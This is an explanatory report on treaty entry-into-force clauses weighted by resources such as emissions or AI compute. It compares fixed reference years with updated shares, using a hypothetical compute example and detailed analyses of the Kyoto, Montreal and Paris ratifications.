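# Fixed Reference Years and Updated Shares in Treaty Entry-into-Force Rules Weighted by Resources

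## How an entry-into-force rule weighted by resources works

A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it, usually long after governments finish negotiating it. Nearly every modern treaty between many states has a clause setting the conditions for this. Most of these clauses require only that a certain number of states ratify. Some also require that the ratifying states together hold a set share or amount of a resource, such as ship tonnage, trade in copper or cocoa, or, in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the carbon dioxide that industrialised countries emitted in 1990. Such a condition is a resource-weighted trigger, and the share or amount required is its threshold.

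Years can pass between the adoption of a treaty and its ratification by enough states, and in that time the resource grows, shrinks or moves. Drafters can fix each state's share at one date or have the shares recalculated from newer data until the treaty enters into force. The same ratifications can bring a treaty into force under one rule but not the other.

### From signature to entry into force

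Most of the law on these steps is in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980, the year it entered into force. A government normally signs a treaty first. Signature can bind the state if the treaty so provides (Article 12), but for most large treaties consent comes later, with ratification, the act by which a state establishes internationally that it agrees to be bound. Acceptance, approval and accession have the same effect, and "ratification" covers them all here. To ratify, the state draws up a document called the instrument of ratification and deposits it, or hands it over. Under Article 16, the state's consent ordinarily takes effect on deposit.

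A state that only signs therefore does not count toward entry into force. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998, and the protocol's United Nations status list shows no ratification date for it.

The depositary is the government, organisation or official that receives the instruments. The Secretary-General of the United Nations was depositary for more than 500 treaties when the United Nations' handbook for drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties*, appeared in 2003. The *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), includes among a depositary's duties examining whether all formal requirements are met. For treaties that set conditions, according to the United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999), the depositary must verify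 that states have fulfilled them and normally determines the date of entry into force. Checking a required number of ratifications only involves counting them, but if the treaty requires a share of world tonnage, someone must also establish the world total.

Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date that it provides or that the negotiating states agree. If they have agreed nothing, it enters into force once all of them have consented, but this default has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. A state that consents later becomes bound on the date of its consent, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under the article's fourth paragraph, the clauses on entry into force apply from the adoption of the text, before the treaty as a whole binds anyone, so the depositary has to work with whatever formula the negotiators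 left, including any gaps.

Before a treaty enters into force, Article 18 requires a state that has ratified it not to defeat its object and purpose, but only so long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". A trigger that keeps ratifiers waiting for many years weakens even this modest protection.

### Why some treaties weigh states

A rule that only counts ratifications treats every state alike. The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, for example, needed forty instruments to enter into force, no matter which states deposited them. Such a rule works badly where a few states hold most of the resource a treaty regulates. The treaty could bind dozens of states that hold little of the resource, while the large holders stayed out and remained free to carry on as before, perhaps gaining business from the states that joined.

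According to the United Nations handbook, the usual reason for stricter conditions is to ensure that states with "significant interests in the subject matter", the main financial contributors, or states crucial to implementation take part from the start. One way to do this is to name the required states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, so each of them has a veto. A resource-weighted rule is more flexible because it requires enough of the large holders to ratify without specifying which, although a state whose own share exceeds the gap between the threshold and 100 per cent also has a veto.

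The weights vary with the subject. The terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group required states accounting for 80 per cent of trade in copper, and those of the jute group required 60 per cent of trade in jute. The 2001 cocoa agreement required at least five exporting countries accounting for 80 per cent of exports and importing countries accounting for 60 per cent of imports, so neither side of the market could bring it into force alone. A 1974 code on shipping lines required 24 states with 25 per cent of world tonnage.

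According to the handbook, these conditions normally delay entry into force. For example, of six consecutive cocoa agreements since 1972, five had not definitively entered into force by 2003. Governments continued to cooperate by applying the agreements provisionally. In June 2003, the governments that had already accepted the 2001 agreement met in London and decided to bring it into force among themselves.

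For artificial intelligence, the obvious candidate for a weight is compute, the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI systems. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research group Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) defines as the chip's peak of 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations per second. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many operations, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million units.

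Compute suits the purpose because it drives what an AI agreement would regulate and because few countries have much of it. According to the notes to one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), recent advances in AI have come mainly from more computing resources. Drafters already use compute to set limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists four that do so, one of which would put clusters above 16 H100s under licensing or monitoring. Those limits apply to training runs and chip clusters, and a trigger would apply the same unit to whole countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, so a treaty ratified by every other country would cover only about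 18 per cent.

### The formula and a three-state example

The basic test is a division:

ratifying states' holdings ÷ total holdings of all states counted ≥ T

The upper figure is the numerator, the lower one the denominator, and T is the threshold. A signatory that has not ratified counts in the denominator but not in the numerator. Triggers that use an amount instead of a share have no denominator. Most treaties also require a minimum number of ratifications, and many prohibit double counting, so that an instrument from the European Union is not counted in addition to those of its members.

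The rule must also specify which states count. To enter into force, a 1984 protocol on paying for air pollution monitoring in Europe needed nineteen ratifiers within the monitoring area whose combined assessment rates (the percentages by which states share the costs of the United Nations) exceeded 40 per cent. Canada and the United States were outside that area, so they did not count towards the nineteen.

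Suppose that three states, A, B and C, hold all the world's compute and adopt a treaty with a threshold of 60 per cent. The treaty will enter into force on the first day of year 3 if the ratifying states meet the threshold on that day. (The Food Aid Convention of 1999 also had a set date. It was to enter into force on 1 July of that year if governments with 75 per cent of the promised aid had joined by the day before.) A and B deposit their instruments of ratification in year 1, C does not, and no state withdraws.

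| Compute, in millions of H100-equivalents | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A (ratified) | 50 | 70 |
| B (ratified) | 20 | 30 |
| C (not ratified) | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |
| Share of A and B, recalculated | 70% | 50% |
| Share of A and B, fixed at year 1 | 70% | 70% |

Under updated shares, the treaty misses the 60 per cent threshold. A and B are still committed and have more compute than before, but C has more than tripled its holdings, so the ratifiers' share has dropped from 70 to 50 per cent. To reach 60 per cent against C's 100 million, A and B would need 150 million between them instead of the 100 million they have. Under fixed shares, A still counts for 50 per cent, B for 20 and C for 30, so the treaty enters into force on schedule. But half of the world's compute is then outside the treaty, and the negotiators had intended to leave out no more than 40 per cent.

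The size of the shift depends only on the difference in growth. If the ratifiers begin with share S, and their holdings multiply by r while those of the outsiders multiply by o, then

new share = (S × r) ÷ (S × r + (1 − S) × o)

When r and o are equal, the share stays the same however much the world total grows, so fast growth alone does no harm to an updated rule. But when growth is fast, a difference between r and o can shift shares quickly. If a country holds half of the world's compute and stops building for a year while everyone else's compute doubles, its share falls to a third. The ratifiers' share can also rise without any new ratifications. It would go from 50 per cent to a threshold of 60 per cent if their holdings grew by a factor one and a half times that of the outsiders' holdings.

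### Four choices inside the trigger

Drafters can decide separately which date's data count, whether the data are later updated, who supplies them, and whether the condition is final once met. Calling shares "fixed" or "updated" does not separate these four decisions.

The reference date, or reference year, is the date whose data determine the shares. It can be well before the negotiations, as with Kyoto's 1990, or in the future. The negotiators in the example could have agreed in year 1 to use data from year 2 and never update the shares after that. The shares would still be fixed, but nobody would have known their values at signing. Drafters sometimes omit the date. The entry-into-force article of the 1984 air pollution protocol refers to "UN assessment rates" without specifying a year, although the United Nations revises those rates periodically.

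Refreshing means replacing the data with data for a later date. It differs from correcting an error in the data for the original date, and a treaty with fixed shares could allow such corrections or forbid them. The simplest way to forbid them is to print the shares in the treaty as a table for one date (a snapshot). Negotiators of the copper, jute and cocoa agreements put such tables in annexes, so the depositary only had to add up the percentages of the states that had joined. A drafter who prefers updated shares must also decide how often to recalculate them, since recalculating once a year and recalculating at every deposit can give different results on the same day.

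Even when the date is undisputed, there is still the question of who supplies the data. The convention that founded what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO) could enter into force only once 21 states had joined, including seven with at least a million gross tons of shipping each. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume. According to the United Nations summary, when the twenty-first instrument arrived, the Secretary-General checked the fleets against the available tonnage data and asked the chairman of the new organisation's preparatory committee to confirm them before announcing entry into force. Such checks can take weeks. In January 2016, PortNews' *Criteria for entry into force of BWM Convention not yet reached* (2016) reported that IMO and its partner IHS Maritime & Trade had been verifying tonnage for a treaty on ships' ballast water since a run of ratifications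 the previous November, and expected to need up to three more weeks.

Ships are listed in public registers, but AI developers rarely disclose how many chips they have. For OpenAI, one of the best-documented developers, Epoch AI estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Errors in such estimates affect a snapshot as well as updated shares, and they last longer in a snapshot. If C had really held 50 million units in year 1 instead of 30 million, the true share of A and B would have been 58 per cent, below the threshold from the beginning, but a table printed in the treaty would still show 70 per cent.

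Finality concerns whether the condition stays met if the ratifiers' combined share later drops below the threshold. If the treaty in the example had made the condition final once met, the 70 per cent reached in year 1 would have been enough, and C's growth would not have mattered, even with updated shares. Finality matters mainly when states reach the threshold before another condition is met, such as a set date or a minimum number of ratifications, because if the threshold is the only condition, reaching it starts the countdown to entry into force at once.

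General treaty law covers only part of this. In the practice described in the United Nations summary, a state that withdraws its instrument before the conditions are met is no longer counted, but a withdrawal after that point does not affect entry into force, even if the waiting period is still running. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty already in force does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Both rules concern states leaving, and neither covers a share that shrinks because the resources of a state that has not joined have grown. One could argue by analogy that conditions once met stay met, but that would not settle whether a share reached in year 1 may be combined with a ratification count reached in year 5.

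A depositary may have to retract an announcement that a treaty will enter into force, even when the rule only counts instruments and requires no estimates. A 1930 protocol on statelessness needed ten instruments. In 1973 Fiji deposited what looked like the tenth, and the Secretary-General gave notice of entry into force. The government in Beijing then objected that one of the other nine, deposited for China in 1935, came from a defunct government and was void. The Secretary-General had to notify states that the conditions had never been met and that the protocol would not enter into force as announced.

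## The Kyoto Protocol: shares fixed at 1990 emissions

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997 as an addition to the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. It limited greenhouse gas emissions only in industrialised countries, for 2008 to 2012, and could not take effect until countries with more than half of that group's carbon dioxide emissions had joined. That took almost seven years. By then American emissions had grown and Russian emissions had fallen sharply, but the entry-into-force rule still weighted both countries by their 1990 emissions.

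### Article 25 and its table of shares

Article 25 sets two conditions. At least 55 parties to the Framework Convention had to ratify, and the ratifiers had to include Annex I parties that accounted for at least 55 per cent of the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of all Annex I parties. Annex I is the convention's list of industrialised countries, among them Russia and other former communist states. Developing countries counted towards the 55 parties but had no weight in the percentage, however much they emitted. Once both conditions held, the protocol would enter into force on the ninetieth day. (The Paris Agreement of 2015 uses the same two numbers, though with a different group of states in the denominator.)

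In the United Nations text, the article's second paragraph defines the 1990 total as the amount that Annex I parties had "communicated on or before the date of adoption" in their first national reports under the convention. This fixes both the reference year and the version of the data. A state could later correct a mistake in its 1990 figure, but the correction would not change its weight.

The secretariat of the Framework Convention (UNFCCC) compiled the reported figures into a table in the report of the Kyoto conference. The total was 13,728 million tonnes from 34 states, ten of which accounted for 88 per cent.

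| State | CO2 in 1990, million tonnes | Share, % | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,957 | 36.1 | never |
| Russia | 2,389 | 17.4 | November 2004 |
| Japan | 1,173 | 8.5 | June 2002 |
| Germany | 1,012 | 7.4 | May 2002 |
| United Kingdom | 584 | 4.3 | May 2002 |
| Canada | 457 | 3.3 | December 2002 |
| Italy | 429 | 3.1 | May 2002 |
| Poland | 415 | 3.0 | December 2002 |
| France | 367 | 2.7 | May 2002 |
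| Australia | 289 | 2.1 | December 2007 |
| 24 others | 1,656 | 12.1 | various |

No state could block the protocol alone, since that would have taken more than 45 per cent of 1990 emissions. The only pair that could block it was the United States and Russia, because the other 32 states accounted for only 46.5 per cent.

According to a footnote to the table, the secretariat left out emissions and removals from land use and forestry because states had reported them in different ways. By later UNFCCC figures, the United States emitted 5,005 million tonnes in 1990 without land use but 4,095 million with it, because its forests absorbed so much. Russia emitted 2,393 million tonnes without land use and 2,579 million with it. Including land use would therefore have lowered the US weight, the largest in the table, and raised Russia's, the second largest.

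The 34 states also do not make up all of Annex I, because the secretariat listed only those that had submitted a first report by the day of adoption. Six states that later filed inventories as Annex I parties are missing: Belarus, Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia, Turkey and Ukraine. (The European Community is not listed separately because its members' emissions are already in the table.) Turkey asked at the Kyoto conference to be taken off the Annex I list, and it joined the Framework Convention only in 2004. Ukraine's 1990 emissions were later put at about 720 million tonnes, more than the United Kingdom's. That would have made it the fifth-largest emitter in the table, but its emissions were not counted because it had not reported in time.

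Ukraine ratified in April 2004, but the running total did not change because Ukraine had reported its emissions late and no later filing could add them. If Ukraine had been counted in both the numerator and the denominator, the ratifiers' share would have been about 47 per cent instead of 44, still short of the threshold.

### The running total, 1998 to 2005

Fiji deposited the first instrument in September 1998. Most of the early ratifiers were developing countries, many of them small islands, and the percentage stayed at zero until March 2001, when Romania became the first state in the table to ratify. That year President George W. Bush withdrew American support for the protocol, which put the United States' 36.1 per cent share out of reach.

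Adding the weights in the order of the deposit dates on the United Nations status list gives the following.

| Date of deposit | States | Running total, % |
|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | Romania | 1.2 |
| November 2001 | Czech Republic | 2.5 |
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland (55th instrument) | 2.5 |
| 30–31 May 2002 | Norway, Slovakia and the 15 members of the European Union | 27.4 |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0 |
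| July–October 2002 | Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Estonia | 37.5 |
| December 2002 | Poland, Canada, New Zealand | 44.1 |
| July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4 |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8 |

Iceland's instrument met the first condition by bringing the number of ratifiers to 55, but only three of them appeared in the table, and those three held 2.5 per cent of the emissions listed there. A rule that counted only instruments would have brought Kyoto into force that August, with obligations on almost no industrial economies. The weighted condition prevented this, which is the clearest argument for having one.

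Eight days later the European Union's members ratified together, and the total rose sharply. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, followed within the week. With the United States and Australia both outside, the remaining states held 61.8 per cent, only 6.8 points above the 55 per cent threshold. Russia, Japan and Germany each held more than this margin, so any one of them could have kept the protocol from entering into force by staying out.

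By the end of 2002, only Russia could still bring the total up to the threshold. Douma later wrote that this did not seem to be a problem at first. But the Russian government hesitated. According to the environmental group Bellona, President Vladimir Putin told a climate conference that Moscow needed more time to study the question. Between December 2002 and November 2004, the total rose by only a third of a percentage point, when Switzerland joined.

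Published totals from this period are slightly lower. IIR's *Kyoto Protocol* (2004), a notice from the International Institute of Refrigeration, gives the convention's own count in April 2004 as 44.2 per cent. The difference from 44.4 comes from rounding. The table prints each state's share to one decimal place, and the printed shares add up to 44.2 before Russia and 61.6 after it. Article 25 does not specify which method to use, but the choice did not affect the outcome because Russia's ratification took the total almost seven points past the threshold.

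Russia's representative handed the instrument of ratification to Kofi Annan, who was the depositary as Secretary-General, at a ceremony in Nairobi, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The status list dates the deposit to 18 November 2004. The protocol entered into force for 128 parties ninety days later, on 16 February 2005.

### The same ratifications with later emissions

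Suppose Article 25 had required the depositary to use the latest emissions data. Countries report their inventories with a lag of about two years, so in November 2004 the latest year would have been 2002. Would Russia's ratification still have been needed for the protocol to enter into force, and would it have been enough?

Emissions had moved a good deal since 1990. UNFCCC's *Key GHG Data*, published in 2005, shows carbon dioxide from the former communist economies in Annex I falling by 39.7 per cent between 1990 and 2003, while that of the other Annex I countries rose by 12.8 per cent. National figures for each year are in UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2004* (2006). The table below applies them to the same 34 states, with the ratifiers as they stood when Russia joined. The column for 1990 uses the weights that actually applied. (Liechtenstein reported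 no figure for some years. At about a quarter of a million tonnes, it makes no difference.)

| Share of the 34 states' CO2, % | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1 | 40.1 | 42.5 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| Russia | 17.4 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Ratifiers without Russia | 44.4 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| Ratifiers with Russia | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 55.4 | 55.7 |

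With 2002 data, Russia's ratification would still have been necessary to reach the 55 per cent threshold. The other ratifiers would have had 44.0 per cent, almost exactly what they had under the fixed shares, and less than 47 per cent even with Australia. Russia would have brought the total to 55.4 per cent, 0.4 points above the threshold, compared with the actual 61.8 per cent, which was 6.8 points above it.

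The United States and Russia account for nearly all of the change. Between the 1990 figures in the Kyoto table and the inventories for 2002, American emissions rose by 859 million tonnes and Russian emissions fell by 823 million, so the total for the 34 states hardly changed. Russia's share fell by about six percentage points and the American share rose by six. Among the other ratifiers, falls in Germany and eastern Europe offset growth in Canada, Japan and Spain. In the previous section's formula, the ratifiers' holdings shrank by a tenth (r = 0.90) while those of the states outside grew by 18 per cent (o = 1.18).

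The smaller the surplus over the threshold, the more countries can block a treaty by staying out. Under the 1990 weights, three of the 30 ratifiers in the table were large enough to do this. With 2002 data, the surplus would have been about 49 million tonnes, and 21 of the 30 emitted more than that. Any one of those 21, including Sweden, Hungary, Bulgaria and Japan, could have blocked the protocol.

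The result also depends on which year's data are used. With figures for 2000, the same states, including Russia, reach only 54.9 per cent, below the 55 per cent threshold. An updated rule could well have produced this result. If Russia had ratified in 2002 along with the Europeans and Japan, the latest inventories would have been those for 2000, and the protocol could not have entered into force until Australia ratified or the ratifiers' share rose. With the next year's data, their share would have been above the threshold again, at 55.4 per cent.

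These calculations make the updated rule look better than it would have in practice, because they use figures that nobody had in 2004. According to UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2003* (2005), Russia had filed no annual inventory since 2000, and its latest figure was for 1999. When a country had not reported, the secretariat usually carried its last reported figure forward. If we do the same for Russia and use the 2002 emissions given in the 2005 report for the other states, the ratifiers reach 55.05 per cent, with a surplus of about 6 million tonnes, less than Latvia's emissions.

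With a margin that small, whether the total reaches 55 per cent depends on rounding. Rounding each state's share to one decimal place before adding, as in the published totals of the time, gives 54.9 per cent. The Kyoto Protocol does not specify a rounding method, so the depositary would have had to choose one to determine whether the treaty was in force.

The list of states matters as much. A drafter who wanted current data would presumably also have wanted to include the states that were missing in 1997. If the 2002 calculation includes all six, Russia's ratification brings the total to 55.3 per cent. If it leaves out only Turkey, whose emissions were growing fast and which did not ratify until 2009, the total is 56.1 per cent.

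This assumes that governments would have made the same decisions under a different rule, and some might not have. If the Russian government had seen the margin shrinking, it might have ratified sooner or asked for more in return. But based on the inventories, Kyoto would probably have entered into force on updated shares, by a few tenths of a percentage point and with some dispute over the result.

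### What the fixed year gave and what it cost

Because the reference year was fixed, every government could work out from December 1997 which combinations of states would meet the emissions threshold. When the United States pulled out, the existing figures already showed that Russia had become essential. The ratifiers' combined share could only rise unless a state withdrew its instrument, so they knew it was not falling during the sixteen months it stood still after Switzerland's deposit. With updated shares, it would have shifted every year with changes in emissions, including those from American coal use and Russia's economic recovery.

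Fixing shares at 1990 emissions also spared the depositary likely disputes over data. In 2006, 34 Annex I parties revised their earlier inventories, and for seven of them the revision changed total base-year greenhouse gas emissions by more than 5 per cent. Under an updated rule, Russia, whose ratification was decisive, would also have had the worst data. In October 2006 it informally supplied its first inventory since 2000, while its own approval procedure was still running. The inventory put its 2002 emissions almost 4 per cent above the 1999 figure that the secretariat had been carrying forward.

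Updating shares has another drawback in a treaty meant to reduce the resource by which it weights states. A state that ratifies and cuts its emissions lowers its own weight, and therefore the ratifiers' share, while a state that refuses and lets its emissions grow gains weight. Germany's share fell from 7.4 per cent in the 1997 table to 6.4 per cent on 2002 data. With updated shares, the United States, which had rejected the protocol, would have come within three points of the 45 per cent at which it could have blocked entry into force alone. Fixing shares at 1990 emissions prevented this shift in weight.

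The drawback was that the fixed shares no longer matched actual emissions. When the protocol entered into force, its ratifiers accounted for 61.8 per cent of the 34 states' 1990 emissions but about 55 per cent of their emissions at that time. The lower share still barely met the drafters' threshold, so using 1990 data did not bring into force a treaty that up-to-date data would clearly have kept out. It would have done so after a few more years of growth in American emissions, or with a somewhat smaller group of ratifiers.

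The largest distortion favoured Russia, whose ratification counted for 17.4 per cent when its emissions in 2002 were 11.3 per cent of the total. The treaty also hardly constrained Russia. Its target for 2008 to 2012 was 100 per cent of its 1990 level, while its greenhouse gas emissions in 2004 were 32 per cent below that level, so they could have grown by almost half without breaching the limit.

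Russia had a veto in 2003 and 2004 on every set of emissions data, because the United States had refused to ratify and the 55 per cent threshold could not be reached without Russia. The inventories therefore give no reason to attribute Russia's bargaining power to the fixed reference year. Updated shares would have reduced Russia's weight but not its leverage, and would also have given leverage to many smaller states.

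Most of the mismatch came from the choice of year. By 1995, two years before the negotiators met in Kyoto, the Russian share had already fallen to 13 per cent and the American share had risen to 40 per cent. A table for 1995 would have been just as certain and just as hard to manipulate. With the 1995 shares, the ratifiers including Russia would have reached 57.6 per cent, about two points from their 2002 share instead of more than six. The arguments for 1990 were that Kyoto measured most countries' targets against that year and that governments had reported on it. Even so, Ukraine and several other states had not filed a figure for 1990 by the end of 1997.

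## The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement: fixed shares in treaties that entered into force quickly

Kyoto's weights had a 1990 reference year and were about fifteen years old when the protocol entered into force, seven years after its adoption. Two other environmental treaties with fixed shares entered into force much sooner after adoption. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did so in January 1989, after less than sixteen months, and the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2016, after less than eleven months. Montreal's shares had little time to go out of date, but many of the Paris figures were already at least ten years old at adoption.

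### Montreal: two thirds of 1986 consumption

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, which are used in firefighting. Both destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. *Article 16*, the entry-into-force clause published by the United Nations Environment Programme, set 1 January 1989 as the starting date, subject to conditions. At least eleven states or regional organisations, together representing at least two thirds of "1986 estimated global consumption" of the controlled substances, had to ratify or otherwise join by then. The parent convention on the ozone layer also needed twenty ratifications. If states met the conditions late, the protocol would enter into force ninety days afterwards.

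Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. Negotiators settled on it late. Two months before adoption, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987) still set the thresholds at nine instruments and 60 per cent of global production, both in square brackets because governments had not agreed on them. UNEP's director had asked governments for import data so that the clause could cover imports too. The lawyers who prepared the draft doubted that global consumption figures would be available, since countries outside the protocol might not supply them. The word "estimated" in the final text allowed for the missing data. Global production and global consumption are nearly equal, because one country's exports are another's imports, but consumption also gives weight to countries that only import.

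Negotiators disputed the size of the threshold until the last days. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reports that the United States proposed at the Montreal conference that any country making at least 10 per cent of the world's CFCs should be able to block entry into force, which amounts to a threshold of about 90 per cent. American officials wanted to protect their industry from competitors in countries that stayed out. The Soviet Union supported the proposal, while Canada, France, Australia and New Zealand opposed it. Tom Clarkson, the head of New Zealand's delegation, compared it to "basing votes at the International Whaling Commission on the size of your catch". To some degree the objection applies to every resource-weighted trigger, since the states with the most to give up get the most influence over whether the treaty starts. The conference adopted a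 two-thirds rule, under which blocking the protocol took more than a third of world consumption.

States ratified the protocol quickly. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, Mexico was the first to deposit its instrument, in March 1988, and deposits by Luxembourg and Portugal on 17 October brought the total past eleven. The consumption condition was met two months later. By mid-December sixteen states had joined, including the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. Together they accounted for a majority of world consumption but not two thirds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*. On 16 December West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Spain, three other European states and the European Economic Community deposited their instruments together, and a UNEP official said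 that the total was now "certainly well above two-thirds". The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, as planned.

The official gave no percentage, and the margin was wide enough that none was needed. If the total had been close to two thirds, the depositary would have had to choose between estimates, because the protocol contains no table like Kyoto's. The Community's instrument could also have caused a dispute. Article 16 forbids counting it in addition to its members' instruments, but does not specify whether it can be counted in place of instruments from members that have not yet ratified. France, Greece and Belgium had still not ratified on 16 December, but all three deposited their instruments by 30 December, so the question no longer mattered when the protocol entered into force.

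Newer data would almost certainly have given the same result. CFC use was growing (American production of the two most common types rose 12.6 per cent in 1987), but a group with exactly two thirds of consumption in 1986 would have dropped to 60 per cent by the end of 1988 only if consumption outside the group had grown about 15 per cent a year faster than consumption inside it.

The American proposal might not have delayed the protocol either. Its main beneficiaries, Japan, the Soviet Union and the Europeans, had all ratified by the end of 1988. But a government that knows it has a veto can ask for something in return for ratifying, as Russia could under Kyoto. The two-thirds rule gave no producer a veto, except perhaps the largest.

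### Paris: one table with data from 1990 to 2013

For the Paris Agreement to enter into force, Article 21 requires ratification by at least 55 parties to the Framework Convention on Climate Change, accounting for at least an estimated 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Unlike Kyoto's Article 25, it counts developing countries' emissions and covers all the main greenhouse gases instead of only carbon dioxide. It defines global emissions as the most up-to-date amount that parties had reported by the day of adoption, 12 December 2015. The reporting deadline is therefore fixed, but the reports can cover different years.

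The Paris Agreement's emissions snapshot mixes years because industrialised countries file inventories every year, while developing countries had to report much less often. The table in UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21* has 2013 figures for most industrialised countries, 2005 for China, 2000 for India and 1990 for Tanzania. The secretariat warned that the total, 37.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, was not an accurate estimate of world emissions.

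*Trends in global CO2 and total greenhouse gas emissions* (2018), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, gives estimates for 2015 that indicate how far the weights were from actual emissions shares. The shares in the last column exclude international shipping and aviation, as the secretariat's table does.

| | Year of data | Emissions counted, million tonnes | Share counted, % | Emissions in 2015, million tonnes | Share in 2015, % |
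|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2005 | 7,466 | 20.1 | 13,410 | 27.5 |
| United States | 2013 | 6,650 | 17.9 | 6,740 | 13.8 |
| European Union (28 states) | 2013 | 4,488 | 12.1 | 4,500 | 9.2 |
| Russia | 2013 | 2,799 | 7.5 | 2,290 | 4.7 |
| India | 2000 | 1,524 | 4.1 | 3,380 | 6.9 |
| Japan | 2013 | 1,408 | 3.8 | 1,500 | 3.1 |
| Brazil | 2010 | 924 | 2.5 | 1,230 | 2.5 |
| Indonesia | 2000 | 554 | 1.5 | 880 | 1.8 |
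| Iran | 2000 | 484 | 1.3 | 830 | 1.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2000 | 296 | 0.8 | 730 | 1.5 |
| World | 1990–2013 | 37,168 | 100 | 48,710 | 100 |

China's 2015 emissions were 80 per cent higher than the figure that set its weight. Part of the gap comes from method, since PBL estimates China's 2005 emissions at 8.4 billion tonnes and China had reported about 7.5 billion. But in PBL's series, China's emissions also grew by 60 per cent between 2005 and 2015. China accounts for about half of the difference between the two world totals. Because of that difference, countries with recent data, such as the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union, have larger shares in the secretariat's table than they had in 2015. Russia's share is larger partly because it reported 2.8 billion tonnes for 2013, while PBL estimates 2.3 billion for that year.

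The mixture also changed which states could block the agreement. A group of states needs more than 45 per cent to keep the rest of the world below 55 per cent. China, the United States and India together hold 48.3 per cent on the 2015 figures, but only 42.1 per cent in the secretariat's table.

A few entries look like plain mistakes. Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, is listed with 4.4 million tonnes, almost as much as Iceland. Sierra Leone is listed with 365 million, more than Spain. Five states, including Libya and South Sudan, have no figure, so they could count towards the 55 parties but not towards the percentage. Any errors remain because the table is fixed, but none of this affected the outcome (Niue and Sierra Leone together have 1 per cent of the total).

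A single year for every country would have made the figures comparable but left out many more countries. India, for example, had reported nothing later than 2000, and Pakistan nothing later than 1994. The drafters could have avoided the problem by using outside estimates such as PBL's, but then governments would have had to accept weights they had not supplied. PBL puts the uncertainty of most national totals at around 10 per cent.

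### The 2016 ratifications

The Paris Agreement opened for signature on 22 April 2016, and a group of mostly small island states ratified it the same day. Yeo explained in *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’* (2016) that these states added to the number of parties but accounted for negligible emissions. On 3 September the United States and China ratified together, adding 38 per cent of global emissions. By 21 September, according to Bioenergy International (2016), 60 parties had deposited instruments, which met the requirement of at least 55 parties.

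Only the emissions threshold remained to be met. Before India ratified, the Center for Global Development put the total share of emissions at 47.79 per cent. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2016) reported that India's deposit on 2 October raised it to 51.89 per cent, with 62 parties. New Zealand added 0.22 per cent on 4 October. According to the United Nations' *Note to correspondents in response to questions about the deposit of instruments* (2016), Austria, Bolivia, Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Nepal, Portugal, Slovakia and the European Union deposited their instruments on 5 October. That brought the total to 58.82 per cent, with 74 parties. In the United Nations' *Paris Agreement Entry into Force* (2016), the Secretary-General, as depositary, announced that states had met the conditions that day and that the agreement would enter into force on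 4 November.

The published total also shows how regional organisations were counted under the Paris Agreement, a question the Montreal Protocol left open. The European Union's members together had 12.08 per cent, but the total rose by only 4.57 points, the combined share of the seven members that had deposited their own instruments. The Union's instrument added nothing for the other 21.

The combined share of the parties that had joined the Paris Agreement exceeded the threshold by 3.82 percentage points. Among them, only China, the United States and India had individual shares larger than that, so only those three could each have kept the threshold from being met on 5 October by staying out. Germany, which had the largest share of that day's ratifiers, had 2.56 per cent.

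With 2015 figures, the ratifiers would probably have reached the threshold three days earlier, when India joined. China, the United States and India would have accounted for 48.3 per cent of emissions, leaving 6.7 per cent for the other 59 parties to supply. Those 59 accounted for 9.8 per cent in the secretariat's table. Even if their combined emissions had not grown since the years in the table, their share of the larger world total would have been about 7.5 per cent. Yeo found a similar effect with carbon dioxide data for 2014, when China and the United States together emitted 42 per cent of the world's total, compared with 38 per cent in the secretariat's table.

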